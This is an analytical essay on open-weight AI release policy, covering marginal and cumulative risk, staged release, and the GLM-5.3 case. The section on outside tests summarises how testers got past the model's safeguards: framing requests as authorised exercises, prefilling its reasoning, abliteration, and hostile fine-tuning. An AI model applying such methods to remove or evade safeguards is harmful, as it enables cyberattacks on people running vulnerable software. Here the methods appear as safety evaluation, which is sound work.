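Developers who publish weights can point to existing models when others object that release is irreversible. If anyone can already download a model that helps with a dangerous task, a second model with the same ability may change little, even though nobody can recall it. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both compared altered versions of their models with existing open-weight models before release. The argument from existing models is sound in principle, but its strength depends on which models a developer counts and on what happens when many developers use it in turn.

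### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, measure it against older technologies such as web search, against closed models, or against some other reference point. If R is the total risk to society from one kind of misuse, then

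marginal risk = R(with the release) − R(baseline)

where the baseline is the world the analyst chooses for comparison. It can be hypothetical, such as a world in which the developer offers the same model only through an API.

Kapoor and colleagues break the estimate into six steps and apply them to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
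|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states search for flaws automatically | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long had automatic search tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already made this possible |
| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own searches | Platforms can remove known images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
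| Evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Many real cases, because people can fine-tune open models on a particular victim |
| Ease of new defences | Good, because defenders can use the same models | Poor for the models themselves, better for specialized versions and for the images |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |

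They judged the marginal risk to be low for software flaws and considerable for the images. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left steps out. Those six studies may still be right, but none shows on its own that open models had increased the risk.

The steps are useful because they show where two people disagree. One may be describing how well a model writes scam emails, while the other is thinking of the spam filters that will catch them. But an estimate made this way goes out of date, as other safety evidence does. The conclusion about software flaws relied on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. That was reasonable in early 2024, but models have since become much better at exploiting flaws, so a developer would have to repeat the analysis before relying on it now.

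### What existing models do to the calculation

In the two-period example from the previous section, a dangerous model did harm of 100 per period, and publishing was better than waiting only if the chance of danger was at most 5.3%. Suppose existing open models would cause 80 of that harm anyway, so that the release adds 20. Publishing a dangerous model then yields 2 × (10 − 20) = −20, and publishing is at least as good as waiting when

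20 − 40p ≥ 10 − 10p, so p ≤ 1/3

A developer could therefore publish the weights with up to a one-in-three chance that the model is dangerous. Existing models can lower the bar a great deal, but it is still higher for publishing than for serving the same model, where the limit rises to 50%.

However, existing models also provide part of the benefit. If b is the benefit the release adds in each period and h the harm it adds, the limit for publishing is

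p ≤ b / (2h − b)

If existing models already supply 80% of both the benefit and the harm, b falls from 10 to 2 and h from 100 to 20, so the limit stays at 5.3%. Existing models lower the bar only if they supply a larger share of the harm than of the benefit, for instance when a new model is no better at hacking than its predecessors but works well in a language they handle badly. A developer that subtracts the existing harm but counts the whole benefit is using two different baselines. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no mechanism for weighing marginal benefits against marginal risks, so the developer has to make sure it uses the same baseline for both.

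### Open and served baselines

Existing open-weight models set a lasting baseline for harm because their developers can't take them back. People will still be able to do harm with them whether or not anyone publishes another. Kapoor and colleagues note that even perfect safeguards on future image models would leave the released ones in use.

A served model is a much less reliable baseline, because its provider can repair its safeguards, restrict access or withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for part of June 2026. Suppose the existing 80 units of harm come from a served model with a hole in its safeguards, and the provider closes the hole after one period. An open release then adds 20 in the first period and 100 in the second. The limit for publishing is

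p ≤ 10/110, or about 9%

rather than one in three. With only an even chance that the provider closes the hole, it is about 14%. In both cases a developer that treated the served model as permanent would accept far too much risk.

The help that attackers can actually get from a served model also matters, and it may be much less than the model could give. An open-weight model may trail the best served models on every test and still add a lot of risk, because its users can remove the safeguards. But a served model's safeguards may not work either. Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to check them, citing research in which fine-tuning defeated a closed model's protections.

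*The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) draws on the same research, in which as few as ten hostile examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. The paper concludes that restricting the distribution of weights addresses one route to an altered model but leaves the underlying weakness in place. The finding is a good reason to include fine-tuning services when measuring what attackers can already do, but a weaker reason to release weights, because the provider still controls a model altered through its service. The model tested is also several generations old, so someone would have to repeat the experiment on current services to learn what attackers can do with them now.

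Developers sometimes justify a release by arguing that a rival will soon publish an equivalent model. Suppose the rival were certain to do so one period later. The second period's benefit and harm would then occur anyway, and the release would add only those of the first period. Publishing would be worthwhile if 10(1 − p) ≥ 90p, which gives a limit of 10%. That is nearly twice the original limit, but much lower than one in three, because the release still brings the danger forward. If the rival might not publish, the limit is lower.

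### How far open models lag behind

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models help show how long such a period might be. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers found the last date on which the best available model was not significantly better than that day's leading open model. When they required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the older model's, the lag grew to six months.

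The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, had an estimated score of 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 ran from about 148 to 159, so the "four months" figure is only approximate.

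In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In the second kind of test, models tried to work through simulated networks on their own. On one of these, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The corresponding gap for most of 2025 was 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a separate cyber index in October 2026. Because the tests differ, this doesn't show that the gap has widened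 again.

AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. But its estimate covers only hacking, not biology, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to draw out the models' abilities, which probably made the open ones look slightly weaker than they are. Epoch's estimate may instead understate the lag, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and closed developers don't always release their most capable models.

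More importantly, a lag behind closed models does not measure marginal risk. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. The first open-weight model to match them will greatly increase the hacking ability that people can download, even if it arrives only four months later. In July, the next leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had not yet matched them. CAISI (2026), in a joint assessment with AISI, found it significantly below the most recent frontier models on preliminary cyber tests.

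### Ten small additions

Marginal risk has another weakness when developers use it in sequence. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so every developer can truthfully claim to have added little while the total keeps growing. If each release adds a fraction g to the risk left by the last, then after n releases the risk has grown by a factor of

(1 + g)ⁿ

With g = 10% and ten releases, this is about 2.6.

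| Added by each release | After five releases | After ten releases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 20% | 2.5 times | 6.2 times |

These figures are invented. Most releases probably add nothing, because a better open model already exists, but the best open model can change quickly. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out in June 2026. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 overtook it in July, and by October GLM-5.3 led Epoch's cyber index. A developer preparing a release that summer could have seen its baseline rise before testing ended.

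Defences may improve between releases and slow or prevent this growth. If they reduced the total risk by 5% after each release, ten releases that each raised it by 10% would multiply it by about 1.55 instead of 2.6. This is why Kapoor and colleagues include new defences among their steps. But the developer making the tenth release cannot control whether anyone builds those defences.

One remedy is for developers to compare every new model with a fixed baseline, set by what people could do on a particular date, and not publish it if total risk would exceed a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 1.5 times the original risk and each release raises risk by 10%. The first four releases would pass, because they bring the total to 1.46, but the fifth would bring it to 1.61 and fail. This rule stops small increases from accumulating past the ceiling, but it is somewhat unfair to the developer of the fifth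 model, which raises risk by the same proportion as the others.

A fixed baseline can also lead to absurd results. Once any developer releases a model above the ceiling, a strict rule would forbid everyone else from publishing even much weaker models, which would add no risk but might bring real benefits. It therefore makes sense to calculate both marginal and cumulative risk. Marginal risk is how much a single release adds, while cumulative risk shows whether many releases have together produced a risk that nobody would have accepted in one step.

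Periodic review could connect the two. Once a year, for example, a body that doesn't publish models itself could estimate how much the total risk has grown, allow for new defences and decide whether to move the baseline. The reviewers have to be willing to leave it where it is, because if they automatically reset it to the current level of risk each year and allow another 50%, the risk can still grow fivefold in four years. They would also need an estimate of total risk good enough to act on. None exists for biology or hacking, so they would have to track substitutes such as the best open-weight scores on a stable set of dangerous tasks.

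### Whether open weights help defenders more

In July 2026 the argument over existing models became a public dispute about who benefits from new ones. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions, on July 24. Microsoft's August copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200 names, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

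The signatories concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that openness still improves security on balance. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. When many teams can examine a model, they find more of its flaws. And if everyone depends on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure, and outsiders may not notice when one goes wrong.

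Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 when closed models would not help it investigate the July breach. The investigation required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the closed models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By running GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, staff did in hours what would usually take days. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, partly to keep stolen credentials in the logs on their own systems.

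This is evidence of a benefit, though it comes from a company whose business is hosting open models. It also shows that safeguards on served models have a downside that their developers can underestimate. But GLM-5.2 was already available and was good enough for the job, so the incident supports keeping a capable open model available to defenders more than it supports publishing the next, more dangerous one. Providers could also meet part of the need by giving verified security teams a less restricted service, although the logs would then leave the defenders' machines.

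Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a post published by Anthropic. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban. He objected that safeguards and monitoring are very hard to apply to open weights, which nobody can withdraw, and that broad access may help attackers at least as much as defenders. He worries most about biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case.

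Both sides may be right, but about different dangers. A software company can send users a fix within days of finding a flaw, so a model that finds flaws can greatly help defenders. But attackers can sometimes act before the fix reaches users. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 took public security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers can respond by shipping fixes faster. Nobody can distribute a new vaccine that way, so evidence that open models help defend software has little bearing on biology.

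Neither side supplied measurements for its general claim. Amodei proposes mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and would use the results to judge whether open ones are riskier. The signatories also favor testing, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a served model, because its provider can react once the harm appears. Applied to published weights, it would often delay protection until after the harm it was supposed to prevent.

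### Claims about trade and China

Much of the July dispute concerned other matters. The signatories argue that open weights reduce costs, prevent dependence on one supplier and strengthen American leadership. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China and to stop companies there from training models on the outputs of American ones on an industrial scale. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) describes the background, including possible US sanctions on Chinese developers and a proposed law requiring a "kill switch" for AI models. These claims may justify a trade policy, but none is evidence of how much risk a particular set of weights would add. Amodei thinks that banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American companies are not the ones likely to misuse them.

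Commercial interests don't settle the question either. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed developers stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open models, and that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a risk that rules will entrench the largest companies. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since it sells the chips on which people run open models. Positions also shifted quickly. Axios grouped OpenAI with Anthropic on July 22, but OpenAI had signed the letter by July 27, when Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

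If a Chinese developer has already published a model with a given dangerous ability, that model belongs in the baseline for an American release, and the same applies in reverse. A prediction that China will publish such a model justifies at most the smaller allowance for a rival's future model, and only to the extent that the prediction is likely to come true.

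## Staged release and what recent decisions required

A developer that lacks the evidence to publish a model's weights can still let people use the model. In a staged release, it widens access step by step and publishes the weights last or not at all. Until then it holds every copy, so it can learn from real use and stop if something goes wrong. This delays publication, but it gives the developer evidence while it can still decide not to publish.

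### What each stage can reveal

Thinking Machines proposes releasing a model in stages, starting with API access for a limited group, then monitored access for everyone, and eventually open weights, with hosted fine-tuning as a step before publication. At each stage, the developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The company stresses that a release can stop short of open weights.

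| Stage | What the developer can learn | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access for vetted partners | Whether skilled testers can draw out dangerous abilities, and which weaknesses defenders should fix | How people it would not have vetted will use the model |
| Monitored general access | Common kinds of misuse, new jailbreaks, accidental harm | What people do who avoid services that keep logs |
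| Hosted fine-tuning | How customers' training changes the model | The effect of attacks that need the weights, or of data that people won't upload |
| Published weights | What researchers report and what public derivatives can do | How people use private copies |

Early access can also improve security. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to its served model Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). But giving such partners access provides little evidence about misuse, because the developer chose them for being unlikely to misuse the model.

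Hosted fine-tuning comes closest to open release, since customers can train the model on their own data. Thinking Machines runs such a service, Tinker, and so has a commercial interest in recommending this stage. It is useful because thousands of customers will try training data that no developer would think of. It is less useful for finding the worst case, because customers normally can't edit the model's internal activity, as refusal ablation requires, and someone with a dangerous dataset has good reason not to upload it. The developer can run both kinds of attack itself at any stage.

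The proposal would also give vetted safety researchers access to the model's weights and internal activity. The developer can end that access if the researchers work on its computers, but giving them a copy of the weights may already be irreversible. LLaMA, for example, leaked a week after Meta gave it to selected researchers.

### Monitored and unmonitored users

Monitored access is meant to show what kinds of misuse may appear once the controls come off. The difficulty is that the people who matter most may wait until then. Let N be the number of people who would misuse the model if nobody were watching, w the share of them who would try it on a monitored service, and d the share of those whom the provider detects. The provider then expects to see

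S = N × w × d

Suppose a provider detects half of the misusers on its service and finds five, which implies that about ten are using it. If one in ten would-be misusers was willing to use a monitored service, there are about 100 would-be misusers, and if only one in a hundred was willing, there are about 1,000. The provider can estimate the detection rate, d, by having its own staff pose as attackers and counting how many it catches. It has no comparable way to estimate the share willing to use the service, w, because people who stay away leave no records.

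Seeing no misuse is also weak evidence. With 100 would-be misusers, a w of 1% and a d of 50%, the provider would see an average of 0.5 misusers and have about a 61% chance of seeing none. The logs may also make the danger look greater than it is, because researchers and bored users often test a new model's limits without intending harm.

Monitored access is better at revealing how people might misuse a model than how many will. A jailbreak that appears in the logs will probably work on a downloaded copy too. Monitored access also provides better evidence about accidents than about misuse, because a company that deploys a customer-service product has little reason to behave differently when the provider is watching.

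### Moving from one stage to the next

A stage provides useful evidence only if some result would stop the developer from continuing. Thinking Machines admits that it has not settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what changes should halt progress, or how to measure whether society's defences are ready. It plans to publish a more detailed framework as it learns from Inkling and later models. These gaps are understandable in a new proposal, but they concern its most important part. Without criteria, staging could merely delay a release the developer had already decided on.

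The stages also have to be different enough to add evidence. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% chance that its model is dangerous. Limited access would expose 40% of dangerous models, monitored access 30% of those that remain, and hosted fine-tuning half of the rest. A safe model always passes. The chance that a model which passes all three stages is dangerous is then

0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 5%

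which is just below the 5.3% limit for publishing in the earlier two-period example. But if the first two stages expose only models that the third would have exposed anyway, the three together catch no more than half of dangerous models, and the chance is about 11%. This could easily happen. If a danger appears only once somebody has removed the refusals, months of ordinary use may add nothing to the fine-tuning stage.

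Defenders need time with a capable model, but, as Thinking Machines points out, the developer must also move through the stages quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant. Each time the developer widens access, more people who might misuse the model can also use it. The proposal leaves the developer to balance these pressures.

### GLM-5.3 from launch to publication

The Chinese developer Z.AI carried out a short staged release in August 2026. It announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios reported that Z.AI would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. In the meantime, selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments.

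Z.AI said the model came close to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at identifying vulnerabilities, though Baptista and Chen of Reuters noted that nobody had independently verified the results. The company said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The same article quotes a Concordia AI researcher who said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with Z.AI, so this praise was not disinterested, but the delay was still a departure from the company's usual practice.

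The weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model, came out on August 27, and those of GLM-5.3 came out on August 28. Only one of the three protections, the refusal training, was included in the released weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts these temporary guardrails with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

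The licence adds an unusual condition that, according to Cornelißen, requires any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $10 billion over twelve months to pass a security review by Z.AI before any commercial use. Z.AI decides what the review covers. The condition gives it some influence over the largest hosts, which have the greatest need to stay within the law, but none over a small host or an individual attacker. The Flash model has a standard MIT licence without this condition.

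Z.AI has published very little about what it learned during the two weeks. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives many capability scores but no results from the safety evaluation, no test of a version with its refusals removed, and no comparison of the safeguards before and after hardening. Cornelißen concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved. Z.AI had also announced how long the delay would be before the tests were finished. Tse and colleagues write that Z.AI published the weights only once its evaluations and preparations were complete. That may be true, but readers can't tell whether any result would have changed the date.

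### What outside testers found

On September 17, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as more capable at hacking than any other open-weight model released by then. It estimated that the model was about four months behind the American frontier on its combined cyber tests. Kumari notes that some of the American models in that comparison were available only to vetted users, whereas anyone could download GLM-5.3.

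Anthropic published results from its own tests on September 29. It used ExploitBench, a set of tasks based on flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and counted only complete, working exploits. GLM-5.3 produced 50 in 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview produced 56 (14%). That difference could easily be due to chance, so the two models are hard to tell apart on this test. The result is also consistent with Z.AI's admission that GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5, because Mythos Preview is an earlier and weaker model in the same series.

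On a second benchmark, GLM-5.3 gained full control over a program's execution in four of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Four successes are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but they show that GLM-5.3 is capable of it.

Kumari describes two experiments in which human researchers worked with the models. In one, GLM-5.3 worked for a day with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. In the other, a researcher gave GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours. This took 20 minutes of the researcher's time and cost $20.40. The people involved worked in security research, so neither result shows that a novice could do the same.

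Anthropic also tried to get past the safeguards.

| How testers made the harmful request | How often GLM-5.3 engaged with it |
|---|---|
| Directly | It refused |
| As part of an authorised security exercise | 64% |
| After writing the start of the model's reasoning for it | 92% |
| To an abliterated version | In every case tested |

Abliteration lowered the refusal rate from above 90% to about 3% and 2% on two of three sets of harmful requests, while general scientific ability stayed broadly the same. Several other developers published modified versions within days of the launch.

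Anthropic competes with Z.AI, sells closed models and wants governments to test capable models independently, so its findings support its commercial and political interests. Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models, but Anthropic chose the attacks and tested its own product, and outsiders don't have the Claude weights that abliteration would require. The 64% figure is the fairest part of the comparison because that attack required only describing the request differently. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders, which would be unexpected in a purely hostile report.

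Tests by the security research firm Irregular point in the same direction. In simulated networks, the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. It refused none of the offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic found that the model refused direct malicious requests, so Irregular may have made its tasks look legitimate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, although the tests were not identical.

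When Irregular tested the model's ability to find vulnerabilities in open-source software, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Some of those successes may therefore reflect recall more than skill at finding new flaws. Recall doesn't explain the browser attack in Anthropic's experiment, where the flaws were previously unknown.

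The Straits Times writes that Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's report, and Kumari's article on Anthropic's tests contains no reply from Z.AI.

### What two weeks could establish

Two weeks are long enough to find some problems and much too short for others. Suppose testers find a particular problem after T days on average, with a constant chance of success each day. The chance that they find it within 14 days is

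1 − e^(−14/T)

| Average time to find the problem | Chance of finding it in two weeks |
|---|---|
| One day | Almost 100% |
| One week | 86% |
| One month | 37% |
| Six months | 7% |

The weakness of the refusals belongs near the top of this table. People had removed the refusals from other open models within minutes or hours, and a developer with full access to the weights could have done the same in an afternoon. The exploit experiments took the model between eight hours and a day. Z.AI could therefore have reached Anthropic's main findings itself before it published anything.

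A thorough assessment probably takes longer than Z.AI's two-week delay. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after the model's release, according to its summary. Its assessment of GLM-5.3 came out 20 days after the weights, and Anthropic's came out after 32 days. These intervals are only a rough guide because they include writing and review, and the teams had other work. But all three were longer than two weeks, and Z.AI also had to use that time to improve the safeguards.

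The safeguards were the hardest part to fix. More refusal training might have made direct requests fail more often, but it would have done little against someone who changed the weights. Filtering the training data would have lasted longer, but it would have required training a new base model, because GLM-5.3 shares its base with GLM-5.2. The old base model would still have been available, since GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June.

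The delay may have helped most by giving defenders a head start. But two more weeks added only about 7% to 12% to the four-to-seven-month lag in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and only for the partners Z.AI had selected. A partner that found a serious flaw on the first day could have reported it and seen it fixed before August 28, but there might not have been time to fix one found in the second week. A fix also protects only the people who install it.

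The most important facts were already known on August 14. Z.AI had measured the model's hacking ability and announced that this ability had grown faster than expected. In the company's own table, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, compared with 32.2 for Kimi K3, so Z.AI couldn't argue that existing open models offered the same ability. The remaining decision was whether publishing a model with that ability was acceptable. More testing would not have settled this unless Z.AI had first decided what level was too high.

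There is a reasonable case for Z.AI's decision. Cornelißen argues that an attacker with the expensive hardware needed to run GLM-5.3 could instead have paid $20 for a commercial model, so the release lowers the barrier less than headlines suggest. This assumes that commercial models would give attackers the same help, which their safeguards may prevent. He also thinks that defenders gain a tool that won't refuse to analyse their own software. This is more convincing, though the vetted partners already had part of this benefit before the weights came out.

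### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* by Tse and colleagues came out after the GLM-5.3 release and uses it as an example. It can't have governed the decision, but since Z.AI co-wrote it, it shows what the company now thinks a developer should do. It estimates the danger of a release from four dimensions:

- Deployment environment, meaning where and under what oversight people use the model.
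- Threat source, which covers the people and failures that could cause harm.
- Enabling capability, meaning what someone could make the model do without its safeguards.
- Societal resilience, or how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can offset. Publishing weights makes the first two worse, so Tse and colleagues want a lower capability threshold for open-weight models. They would let it rise later if outside researchers help find and reduce threats.

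This structure is sensible, but it gives developers little help with the calculation. The dimensions have no units, and the framework relies on a "holistic judgment" instead of a test for each. Resilience is particularly hard to use. The same model may be acceptable in a society with well-maintained software and unacceptable in one where hospitals run old systems, yet published weights reach both. A cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared places its model might affect, but the framework does not require this.

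The assessment puts a model into one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights if the risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages access. In the red zone, where a model crosses a specific red line, the developer suspends or postpones the release. The red lines cover areas such as hacking and biological threats, and come from a companion framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

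Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 to illustrate staging, but they don't assign it a zone. If full publication requires a green rating, Z.AI would have needed to show that an abliterated GLM-5.3 posed a broadly acceptable risk. The model card contains no such argument. If a yellow-zone model can also be released with open weights at the end of staging, the framework needs to specify what evidence would justify that last step, which neither it nor Thinking Machines' proposal does.

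The evidence it requires before release is fairly demanding. Developers should attack their own models through fine-tuning, direct changes to weights and internal activity, merging, compression and other methods, and give auditors full access. They should compare the results with existing tools. They should also retest the affected parts after any material change in training, tools or the form of release. This last condition suits staged release because moving from an API to public weights calls for new tests even when the model has not changed.

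How much testing a model needs depends partly on how it compares with the best closed models. A model beyond that frontier needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one level with it needs standardised tests, and one well below it needs only lighter measures. It isn't clear where GLM-5.3 belongs. It was four months behind on CAISI's combined tests but about level with Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Under this rule, a model that poses a given level of danger can also receive less scrutiny as closed models improve. The framework partly corrects for this by calling for developers to review periodically whether risks have accumulated over successive releases.

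Tse and colleagues argue that risk estimates for open-weight models are more uncertain because tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are. They want developers to account for this when reporting and using an estimate, but they don't explain how, and the method can determine whether a model is released. Suppose a developer estimates a 4% chance that an open release is dangerous, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%, and the limit is 5.3%. The developer would publish if it goes by its best estimate, but not if it requires the whole range to be below the limit. With a range of 3% to 5%, it would publish under either rule.

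If a developer later moves a published model into the red zone, the framework requires a shift to "ecosystem-level responses". The measures it describes elsewhere include identity checks and monitoring by hosting platforms, tracing derivatives, and shared systems for warnings and incidents. It doesn't specify who must act, how quickly, or who pays. This would be a large task for GLM-5.3, whose model card listed 410,074 downloads in the previous month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. Some downloads are surely duplicates, but there would still be far more copies than anyone could trace. For hacking, the most useful response would probably be to fix vulnerable software quickly, since this protects people whatever happens to the copies.

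### Meta and the EU Code of Practice

Tse and colleagues cite the second version of Meta's own policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, as a developer's acknowledgement that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped. If Meta can't rely on monitoring, its evidence has to come mainly from tests before release. The person close to Meta who spoke to the Financial Times described such a procedure, but gave no numerical threshold for "catastrophic" risk or "sufficient" mitigations.

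The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies to many developers. According to Tse and colleagues' summary, providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk, meaning the potential for large-scale harm, must evaluate the model, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Evaluations and attack tests produce evidence before release. Reporting incidents is much harder when people run the model privately, and cybersecurity can protect the weights from theft only until the developer publishes them. None of these duties sets a score or level of risk at which a developer must withhold the weights.

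| Approach | Evidence it asks for before weights are public | Numerical limit for release |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' proposal | Safety tests, including with guardrails removed, and evidence from earlier stages | None yet |
| Tse and colleagues' framework | Tampering attacks, full-access audits, comparison with existing models | None; a judgment across four dimensions |
| Meta's procedure, as the person close to the company described it | An assessment of capabilities and, for catastrophic risk, sufficient mitigations | None given |
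| EU Code, as Tse and colleagues summarise it | Model evaluation and adversarial testing | None given |

There are good reasons to avoid a single numerical limit. Benchmarks become outdated, developers may train their models to score just below the limit, and the same test result means different things for hacking and biology. But without a limit, two developers can hold the same evidence, follow the same framework and reach opposite release decisions, and an outsider can't show that either broke the rules.

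A developer could set a limit for one release without claiming that it applies to all of them. For instance, Z.AI could have announced on August 14 that it would withhold the weights if an abliterated GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in more than 5% of ExploitBench attempts. If the altered model did about as well as the one Anthropic tested, which scored 12%, it would have failed under that limit but passed under a limit of 15%. Nobody has shown that the model becomes too dangerous at either figure, so people could reasonably have criticised whichever one Z.AI chose, but they would have had two weeks to do so before the weights were public.
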